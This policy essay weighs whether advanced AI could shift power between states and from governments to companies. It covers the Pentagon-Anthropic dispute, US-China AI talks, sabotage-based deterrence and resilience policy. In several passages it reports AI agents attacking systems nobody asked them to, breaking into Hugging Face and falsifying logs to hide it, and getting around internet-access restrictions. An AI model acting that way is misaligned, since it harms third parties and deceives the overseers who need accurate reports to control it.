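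In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI was quickly getting better at carrying out long attacks on simulated networks. In September it said that in more than a quarter of runs, a test version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off had carried out a simulated attack that nobody had asked for. An earlier OpenAI model had done so much less often. That month OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework.

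AI agents have also broken into real systems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

This is good evidence that AI can carry out serious attacks, but weaker evidence that a state could defeat another with them. Simulated networks may lack staff who would notice an intruder and shut it out. A model that attacks targets outside its instructions would also be a dangerous weapon, since it might hit a neutral country's hospitals. Engineers can restore a power grid, often within days or weeks. Even after a complete blackout, a nuclear-armed state would still have its missiles, unless the attacker could disable those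 too. A state with a four-month lead in cyber operations could therefore do enormous damage without gaining a decisive advantage.

The lead may also be short. Most estimates have put the best freely downloadable models between a few months and about a year behind the best closed ones. If these estimates are right, a rival that fell behind could soon download something close to what the leader had. The leader would have enough time to run a cyber campaign before then, but far too little to build a fleet.

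These estimates leave out models that companies haven't released, so the real gap could be larger. A rival also needs chips to run what it downloads. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both the number of AI chips a country has and the quality of its models. With a tenth as many chips, a country could run only about a tenth as many copies of the same hacking system. But a small group can do harm with a few copies, so freely available models may weaken the leading state's advantage and make every state less safe.

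### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can prevent a strategic monopoly by threatening to sabotage any attempt to gain one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. It works roughly as follows:

1. One state begins a project to build superintelligence. Its rivals feel threatened whether it succeeds or loses control of the system.
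2. The rivals spy on the project to learn how far it has got.
3. If it looks dangerous, they sabotage it secretly, for instance by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often.
4. If that doesn't work, they openly attack its cooling or power supply through cyberspace. In the last resort they bomb the data centres or threaten something else the state values.
5. Every state expects this response, so none attempts a monopoly.

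Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably protect an AI project meant to give a state a decisive military advantage. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and insiders could betray it afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already in this position, whether or not those powers recognise it.

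The scheme depends on rivals seeing the danger in time. Satellites can find a large data centre, but it looks much the same whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. An improvement in algorithms might not be visible at all. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies would take only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site and report only whether it was breaking agreed limits, without revealing any secrets. They call this speculative, and it would require both sides to trust the inspector.

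Rivals also have to know when to act. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the threshold to AGI as unknown and "potentially unknowable". A rival may act too late if it waits for certainty, or wreck an ordinary business if it acts early. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that rivals watch for fully automated AI research instead of AGI itself. But automation seems to be arriving gradually. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research by August 2026, and it isn't obvious how large a share would justify an attack.

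The most serious difficulty with deterrence by sabotage is escalation. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, but a state using sabotage must attack first, in peacetime, because of what a rival might build. The victim could mistake the sabotage for the start of a war, or decide to treat it as one.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce this danger by agreeing in advance what each step of escalation would mean and by putting data centres far from cities. They also recommend disguising cyberattacks as ordinary technical faults. The disguise would make retaliation less likely, but it conflicts with deterrence, because a government that blames a failed training run on a software bug will try again. To deter rivals, a state would have to make its threat public, even if it kept each attack secret.

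History only partly supports the scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iran's enrichment equipment. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both can. Their leaders might prefer to live with a rival's lead, as American leaders eventually did with China's bomb.

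A defender of the scheme could reply that sabotage only needs to cause delay. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections, after which AI development could continue more safely. They don't intend the stand-off to last for decades. This plan is more plausible than permanent deterrence, but it requires rivals to negotiate while they spy on each other and prepare to break each other's computers.

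### The American and Chinese talks

Negotiations on AI have begun, though on a much smaller scale. At a September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

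The governments had not publicly said what would count as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would answer the hotline. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that an agent getting into websites without permission would be a likely reason to call, but that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. The hotline could prevent a war from starting by mistake if one country could quickly tell the other that an intrusion was an accident. But the other country would have to believe it, and a state deliberately sabotaging a rival's AI would have good reason to use the same excuse.

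Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement Bessent described would extend that promise to other major operations.

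TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying. Checking would be very hard, because the same drone could look identical to the enemy whether or not a human made the decision. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that officials scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. In the Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian hoped the round would settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly.

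The talks don't show whether either government expects a decisive advantage. The United States still restricts China's access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Rivals in that position have little reason to accept limits on the race itself. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

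### The example of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons changed strategy within a few years without spreading through the economy. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two more to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month. Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with nuclear fission, which had complicated strategic effects but few military uses. A country can keep nuclear weapons without a strong civilian nuclear industry. North Korea is poor and technologically backward in most respects, but even the United States treats it cautiously because it has nuclear weapons.

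Ding's theory therefore can't rule out a sudden change. AI could take decades to transform most armed forces and still, in its first few years, produce one weapon that changes what states dare to do. Evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology is little help in predicting whether that will happen.

The bomb also shows that a technological lead is hard to turn into control over other countries. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet Union's first test in 1949. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first, the Soviet army was large and close to western Europe, and American leaders were reluctant to start another war.

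Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that superintelligence would keep producing inventions, including some that would make retaliation impossible. That would be a much greater advantage than the early atomic bomb gave. But a government would still have to build and deploy those inventions, trust them to work the first time, and be willing to use them, and a lead of a few months leaves little time for this.

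### Better weapons or a new balance of power

If the United States and China both used AI to find targets twice as fast, a war between them would be deadlier, but neither would necessarily be better able to coerce the other. Defence budgets, contracts and impressive demonstrations therefore can't show that AI is changing the balance of power.

The behaviour of nuclear states would be more revealing. If they stopped trusting their submarines to stay hidden, they might build more warheads, move their missiles more often or prepare to launch them at shorter notice. Any of these would suggest that they thought a rival could soon disarm them, though they might be wrong. A major power giving way in a dispute after its rival gained an AI capability would be stronger evidence, if nothing else had changed between them. In cyber operations, the sign of a decisive advantage would be that a well-defended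 country could not restore its essential systems for weeks after an attack, while the attacker kept its own running.

Ding's theory would gain support if a country spread AI through its factories, repair depots and supply offices, and over ten or twenty years its forces became stronger than those of a rival with equally good models. It would lose support if a country with a weak economy and few engineers used AI to become a leading military power within a few years.

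A decisive strategic advantage would let one state make binding decisions for people in every other country, whereas even a large change in the balance between states might otherwise leave each country's own government much as it was. The winning state's own citizens might also lose their say in government, since a leader who could defeat every foreign army might not need their consent to stay in power.

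## Who decides about advanced AI, governments or companies

Private companies built the leading American models of 2026, and they set conditions on who may use them and for what. A leader who wanted AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies, or to govern without his citizens' consent, would probably have to get it from one of these companies. If a company can refuse a government and the government can't override it, some political authority may already have passed to companies.

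One way to check who decides is to look at who refused in each 2026 dispute and whether anyone obeyed. A refusal doesn't prove much by itself. A printer who turns down a government job hasn't taken power from the government, which can hire another printer. The refusal matters politically if there is no other printer, or if it restricts people who never agreed to the printer's terms.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

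American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of it. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind.

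Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He called their concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would treat Claude as dangerous, labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from government work, or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the restrictions.

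Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Some agencies blocked Claude the same day.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and two courts reached opposite results. One statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. In August the California court held that Anthropic didn't fit that description and that the government had unlawfully punished it for public criticism. The other statute covers the same kind of risk from "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under this broader wording, without finding hostile intent. Steptoe's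 *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that one of the three judges dissented, and that the dissenting judge read the second statute as requiring malice too.

The wider ban therefore ended, but the exclusion from Pentagon contracts remained. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

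Anthropic refused to sign and nobody forced it to, but the Pentagon didn't have to accept the company's terms either, because it could turn to other suppliers. Switching suppliers took time. The military went on using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting repeated in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a migration that would finish about seven months after Trump's order. By 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was saying that the Pentagon didn't use Claude for "war activities".

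The courts did better than either side. The government obeyed a preliminary injunction against the wider ban for more than five months before the August ruling. The company needed a federal judge to protect it from a federal department, so this case is weak evidence that private power is replacing the state.

### Was there a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The evidence in the California case mostly contradicts him. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and couldn't alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had it. The two restrictions were contract terms that the company had no technical means to enforce.

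Michael's sworn account is more worrying. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. If that is accurate, a commander could have needed the company's consent in the middle of an operation. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage terms.

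A better version of the government's case doesn't depend on that phone call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. The appeals court made the related point that training can influence what a model refuses to do long after the company has handed it over. Its example was weak, because the model that had refused researchers' questions at one agency was the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. But the general concern is sound, because an army that relies on a model also relies on its developers' choices, including some they may not have noticed making.

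The Pentagon may have objected to more than the restrictions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it had punished another supplier for keeping. But this is OpenAI's own description, and small differences in the wording could allow very different uses.

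### Who may use the cyber models

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were asking for Anthropic's most capable cyber model. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model, Claude Mythos, before giving outsiders access in April, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Participants in the company's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed, but an agency without access could reasonably worry that attackers would find the flaws in its software first.

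On 1 December Anthropic made a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.2, available on a cloud service for American government work. Public cybersecurity teams that want it have to pass the company's own verification programme. Likewise, OpenAI said in September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic, a private firm, is therefore deciding which public officials qualify to use a tool for defending public systems. This is limited evidence of a shift in authority, because suppliers of dangerous goods often check their customers, and a company that gave such a model to anyone who asked would face far more criticism. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had turned away an agency that badly needed the model and had no alternative.

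### Pauses and promises

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company paused training and most other tool use by its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Wall Street Journal, though it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

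In this case, the company imposed the pauses on itself, and its staff complied. As far as is publicly known, no government ordered the pauses or decided when they should end. The company also supplied most of the evidence about whether stopping was necessary and whether the new safeguards were good enough. Manufacturers also recall faulty products voluntarily, but an outside inspector can usually examine those products.

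The White House chose to rely on this kind of self-restraint. On 29 September six companies signed its one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make the company fix what the auditor finds. None of them lets a public official stop a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has no formal means of enforcement.

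Officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January 2027. In early December it was too soon to tell whether the companies would obey an auditor who said no.

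Trump had also set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy, and it has 120 days, until the start of February, to report. Its head, Jay Clayton, seems to want more than promises. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says the force is considering mandatory incident reports. He also describes telling Anthropic to help repair the affected systems after its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Police can enforce rules, so the comparison will be apt only if the force recommends enforcement powers and somebody grants them.

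### What the law can compel

Governments already have some binding powers over AI:

- Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from companies that make general-purpose models, order them to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine them.
- California has required the largest developers since January to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.
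- New York will require large developers to publish similar plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, starting in January 2027.
- An Illinois law in force since January governs employers instead of developers. They must tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and they may not use it in ways that discriminate.

None of these state laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model. The Commission's power is the only one listed that comes close to a public veto over a model, and it applies only in Europe.

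Older, more general laws may matter as much. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is relying on its Unfair Competition Law and wants to force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them securely. It is also seeking $2,500 per violation, a small sum for OpenAI unless the court counts a great many violations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from risky practices, which could cost the company much more. OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

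The case was undecided in early December. If California wins, a judge will tell an AI company how to run its laboratory under a law that doesn't mention AI, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of existing institutions. But the state sued four months after the attack, and Australia's parliamentary inquiry into the OpenAI agent's breach of the health data portal could also only examine what had already happened.

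### Three older arrangements

The East India Company is the most extreme example of a business with political authority. It began as a trading company in 1600, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and eventually had a larger army than Britain's. Parliament began regulating it in 1773, but the Crown took over its territories only in 1858, after a major rebellion. So far no AI company collects taxes or commands troops. If AI companies are on the same path, they will take on public functions one at a time while the state profits, and governments will recover control slowly and probably after a disaster.

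The history of the telephone company AT&T suggests a milder future, in which the White House accord would develop into regulation while a few companies stayed very large. Facing an antitrust case in 1913, AT&T promised the government that it would connect rival companies to its long-distance lines and stop buying competitors without approval. Federal regulation of telephone service became much stronger in 1934, and the government broke up AT&T in 1984. For most of that time, AT&T dominated the industry without putting the government's authority in doubt. But AT&T had a strong reason to keep its promises because the government could take it to court. The accord's signatories face less pressure, apart from a Federal Trade Commission investigation of leading AI companies.

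The American government thought nuclear materials too dangerous for private hands, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it the sole owner of the country's fissionable material. Congress let private firms own reactors only in 1954. If AI followed this precedent, a government that really saw it as a decisive weapon would take it over early. Hegseth took a small step in that direction when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but he didn't carry out the threat. Taking over AI would be much harder, because companies paid for its development and a thief can copy a model without removing anything. In 1946 the government had built the bomb itself and could put guards around the uranium.

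### Bargaining, or something new

Most of what happened in 2026 looks like ordinary bargaining between a government and large firms. A supplier rejected a contract term and lost the customer. It sued, winning one case and losing another. A state prosecutor took action against a different company, and federal officials negotiated promises weaker than a law. Oil companies, banks and arms manufacturers have had the same kinds of dealings with governments.

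Some facts don't fit that account well. Arms manufacturers don't usually tell the Pentagon which lawful operations it may carry out with their products, and the Pentagon doesn't usually give an American company a label meant for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. It is also odd for a government to treat a company as a security risk while its own cybersecurity teams apply to the company for access. And when OpenAI's agents proved hard to contain, OpenAI alone decided what was safe enough to continue.

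The alternative reading is that companies have begun to control capacities that states regard as their own, such as surveillance, cyber defence and the use of force. That would explain why Hegseth reacted so strongly to two restrictions that Anthropic couldn't enforce. But it doesn't explain how easily agencies gave up Claude, or why Anthropic's supposed power gained it so little. Amodei also wrote during the dispute that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He was claiming only a right to withhold his product.

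The bargaining account is the better one for now, because the companies gained influence but not an accepted right to make decisions for anyone else. However, both accounts may be wrong about where authority is shifting. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the September ruling could let the government act against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its aims. Anthropic raises the same concern in its request for a rehearing. If the ruling stands, some authority will have moved from companies and courts to the executive.

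A company that refuses to supply a ruler with autonomous weapons and mass surveillance can act as a check against a coup, much as the KGB officers did in 1991. This check is fragile because it depends on the judgement of unelected executives and lasts only until another company with a good enough model agrees to the ruler's terms.

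## What each view recommends, and how to act while unsure

Governments can't count on AI companies to refuse dangerous requests, so they need protections of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means limiting harm and speeding up recovery whatever the threat is. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which keeps powerful AI in few hands by restricting who may build or obtain it. Some people who expect AGI to change who rules don't want nonproliferation, because someone plotting to seize power would benefit from AI that only a few people control.

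### Resilience against misuse

A criminal can use a new AI model on the day he gets it, without reorganising a company around it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, therefore accept that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, although it is their main reason for expecting AI to affect jobs slowly. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and governments can help the defenders.

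Their main example is computer security. When self-spreading programs called worms began causing billions of dollars of damage, companies improved browsers and operating systems, installed fixes faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to the internet in response. Programmers also built "fuzzers", which feed a program huge amounts of unexpected input to see what breaks it. Anyone, including attackers, can download these tools, which have long found flaws at a scale no person can match. Defenders still had an advantage, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing.

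A similar approach could work for biological weapons. Someone who gets instructions from an AI still has to buy materials, use specialised equipment and learn skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can improve screening of synthetic biology orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

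The transition could still be rough. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that many hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended. AI can also find software flaws faster than people fix them, and a small hospital may have nobody to install the fixes. Resilience also depends on being able to recover. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but a country may be unable to restore elections after a successful coup.

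### What nonproliferation would cost

Thompson argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" rules against selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the more extraordinary a measure is, the stronger the justification it needs. In their view, a measure is more extraordinary the more it has of these features: it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses the normal process of government.

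They don't oppose every restriction. They think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on chips a modest intervention. But they object to keeping advanced capabilities from the public for years. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, because its core methods are well known and freely available models are only months behind the best. Chips are a partial counterexample, since training a leading model takes many of them, but chip controls do much less to stop people from running a model that already exists.

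To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to restrict downloadable models, limit access to the others and license new ones. A few companies would then control the permitted models, and officials would have power over what those companies could release. The policy would also create single points of failure. If three licensed models each served a third of a country's hospitals, a flaw in one could disrupt a third of the hospitals at once. And if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions would fail, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

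Narayanan and Kapoor also expect demands for control to keep growing as AI improves. Their examples give this mixed support. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way to read encrypted messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually reversed these restrictions. A 1995 proposal to ban bomb-making information on the internet became law only in a narrower form. These cases show that a democracy can withdraw controls that go too far. But terrorism after the invention of dynamite contributed to a lasting expansion of government surveillance.

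They say governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the American government is bad at all of this. It is much easier to issue an order to a handful of companies. But this explanation weakens their case, because a government that has failed to build resilience so far may go on failing.

### Dividing control and slowing development

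The structural view leads to proposals to stop any one person or organisation from controlling too much AI. For example, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's precautions against coups include using multiple suppliers and auditing AI for hidden loyalties. Suppose an army replaces 10,000 soldiers with armed drones. Parliament could require the army to buy the drones from two suppliers, send a record of every change in their instructions to an outside inspector, and get a judge's consent before using them inside the country. Someone plotting a coup would then need accomplices, as they would have with human soldiers.

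Surveillance needs similar checks. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Dean Ball pointed out that the American government generally can't collect citizens' private data directly without a warrant. But agencies can buy much of the same data from commercial brokers, and AI could make it practical to examine everyone's. A law could limit this more reliably than contract terms like Anthropic's.

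Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to nonproliferation hardly apply to these proposals, which mainly restrict officials and large suppliers. The objections also hardly apply to giving the public a share in AI companies.

Slowing development is harder to reconcile with their view. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) proposes using a slowdown to develop ways to detect secret AI projects, test dangerous capabilities independently and monitor incidents jointly. The slowdown has to be coordinated, because a country that slowed down alone could lose its lead. The article puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 15% in China. An agreement between the two would therefore cover most of it, but would also leave two governments deciding the pace for everyone else.

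### When precaution pays

Suppose a government has to choose between assuming that AI will remain a normal technology and taking precautions against a political transformation. If it wrongly assumes normality, it loses L1. If it takes precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, it loses L2. With *p* as the probability of a transformation, assuming normality costs *p* × L1 on average, while precaution costs (1 − *p*) × L2. Precaution is therefore the better choice when:

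*p* > L2 ÷ (L1 + L2)

If L1 is nine times L2, the threshold is 10%. A government that thought a transformation unlikely, at 15%, should still take precautions.

This calculation assumes that the precautions would work perfectly. If they prevent only a share *s* of the loss, the threshold becomes L2 ÷ (*s* × L1 + L2). The precautions could also cause the kind of loss they were meant to prevent, for instance if a president used licensing powers to take control of AI. A one in five chance of such a loss would add a fifth of L1 to L2, or 1.8 in these invented examples, where L1 is always 9.

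| Precaution | L2 | Share of L1 prevented | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works perfectly | 1 | All | 10% |
| Works partly | 1 | A third | 25% |
| Works partly, with a one in five chance of causing such a loss | 2.8 | A third | 48% |
| Very cheap and rather weak, such as incident reporting | 0.05 | A tenth | 5% |

The same probability can therefore justify one precaution but not another. Someone who puts the chance of a transformation at 15% should favour incident reporting but oppose a licensing law that might itself concentrate power.

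An AI slowdown could do less harm if companies adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor predict. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most companies are far from making full use of the AI they already have, citing an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* adds that companies could use the extra time to redesign jobs instead of eliminating them. If so, businesses might lose little from a pause of a year or two. But a slowdown could also do harm by delaying discoveries and giving more power to the governments that enforce it.

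### Probabilities nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such probabilities at all. In the subtitle of their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call the practice "pseudo-quantification". The essay is about existential risk, but the problem is much the same for political authority. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there is no record of societies that built AGI. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years, which would be hard to distinguish from 5% or 40% on the evidence. With a threshold of 10%, the choice would therefore depend on differences that nobody can measure. L1 and L2 are just as uncertain.

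One reply is that inaction also implies a judgement about probability. A government that rejects the perfect precaution in the table acts as if the chance of a transformation were below 10%, even if its ministers refuse, perhaps with good reason, to name a number.

This reply is right, but it is a stronger argument against doing nothing than against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to do a lot. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they made reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy and argued that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. That is a reason to prefer measures that work tolerably well under either view, but policymakers still need to judge whether resilience would be enough if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong.

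*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the idea that people can label some risks "speculative" and then give them low priority. This objection is stronger when the harm can't be reversed. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a report which argues that the most extreme harms might leave nobody able to learn from the failure. In that case, it would be too late to follow the usual method of waiting for evidence and then correcting the law.

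Governments can still use the threshold without trusting an exact probability. If a measure is worth adopting at both 5% and 50%, they don't need to settle which estimate is closer. If the threshold falls inside the range that people dispute, a government could adopt the measure for two years and require a new vote to renew it. This would limit the damage from a mistaken precaution, but only if the people who gained power from it couldn't prevent the vote.

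### Doubting a boom and still wanting rules

Someone can reject the most dramatic economic forecasts and still fear AI's political effects. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, published in October 2025, the political scientist Fukuyama (2025) mocked Silicon Valley's worship of geniuses and argued that AI could not build a new society by itself. He wrote in another column, *Delegation and Destruction*, that learning more about AI's possible future had made him better appreciate its real dangers. By September 2026 he reportedly favoured regulation and a negotiated slowdown but still rejected predictions of explosive growth.

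These positions are consistent. Explosive growth would require factories, laboratories and supply chains to change, but a government could use AI to identify its critics even if the economy grew by 2% a year. Slow productivity growth therefore can't settle whether AI needs political limits.

An article in the magazine Persuasion dismisses fears of runaway superintelligence and opposes a treaty to ban it, but still calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. So people don't split neatly by whether they expect superintelligence, even on whether new models should need approval.

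Other writers recommend preparing without first deciding which view is right. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* assumes a real possibility that AI will bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years, and that what AI could do and how to govern it are deeply uncertain. It proposes building governments' capacity now so that they have more choices later. This is sensible if the capacity consists of people who can inspect a data centre or test a model, but riskier if it includes emergency powers, because a later government might be the first to use them.

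### What both camps accept

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams met some of their opponents at a workshop in July 2025. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) explained what they agreed on.

Both sides expect AI to remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Both also accept that things would not be normal if companies developed and deployed such systems within a decade. The *AI 2027* side thought this more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it, because they think strong AGI would need slow feedback from real-world use as well as laboratory work.

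Some of their shared predictions already look doubtful. They thought AI before strong AGI wouldn't be able to work autonomously for long periods, and that in early 2029 it still wouldn't independently discover new science. By late 2026 models could reportedly finish tasks of about a work week, and OpenAI had released manuscripts that, according to Mint, claimed to solve 377 open mathematical questions. But most of the policies they agreed on would be useful either way:

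- Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should evaluate models during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers should have stronger legal protection.
- Governments should employ people who can track what AI can do and how it is spreading.
- Information about new capabilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly, so that no company can go through rapid self-improvement in secret.
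- Current AI should not have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.

The last of these matters most for political authority, because it would keep people in some of the positions where they can refuse an order. But the agreement covers only current systems. The *AI 2027* side thinks it might eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI that has been rigorously proven safe.

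Narayanan and Kapoor complained in May 2026 that the federal government had yet to act on transparency and auditing, even though both sides supported such action. State laws and the voluntary White House accord only partly cover these areas.

The sides disagree about whether governments should be able to stop a model before it does harm. According to Editorji's *AI risks are here, time for tough rules*, Amodei wants independent tests for models above a certain amount of computing power, with the government able to block a release if the risk is unacceptable. He compares this to aircraft testing. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the consequences of such licensing, especially for models that anyone can download. The sides also disagree about how far control can substitute for alignment. The *AI 2027* side expects safeguards other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

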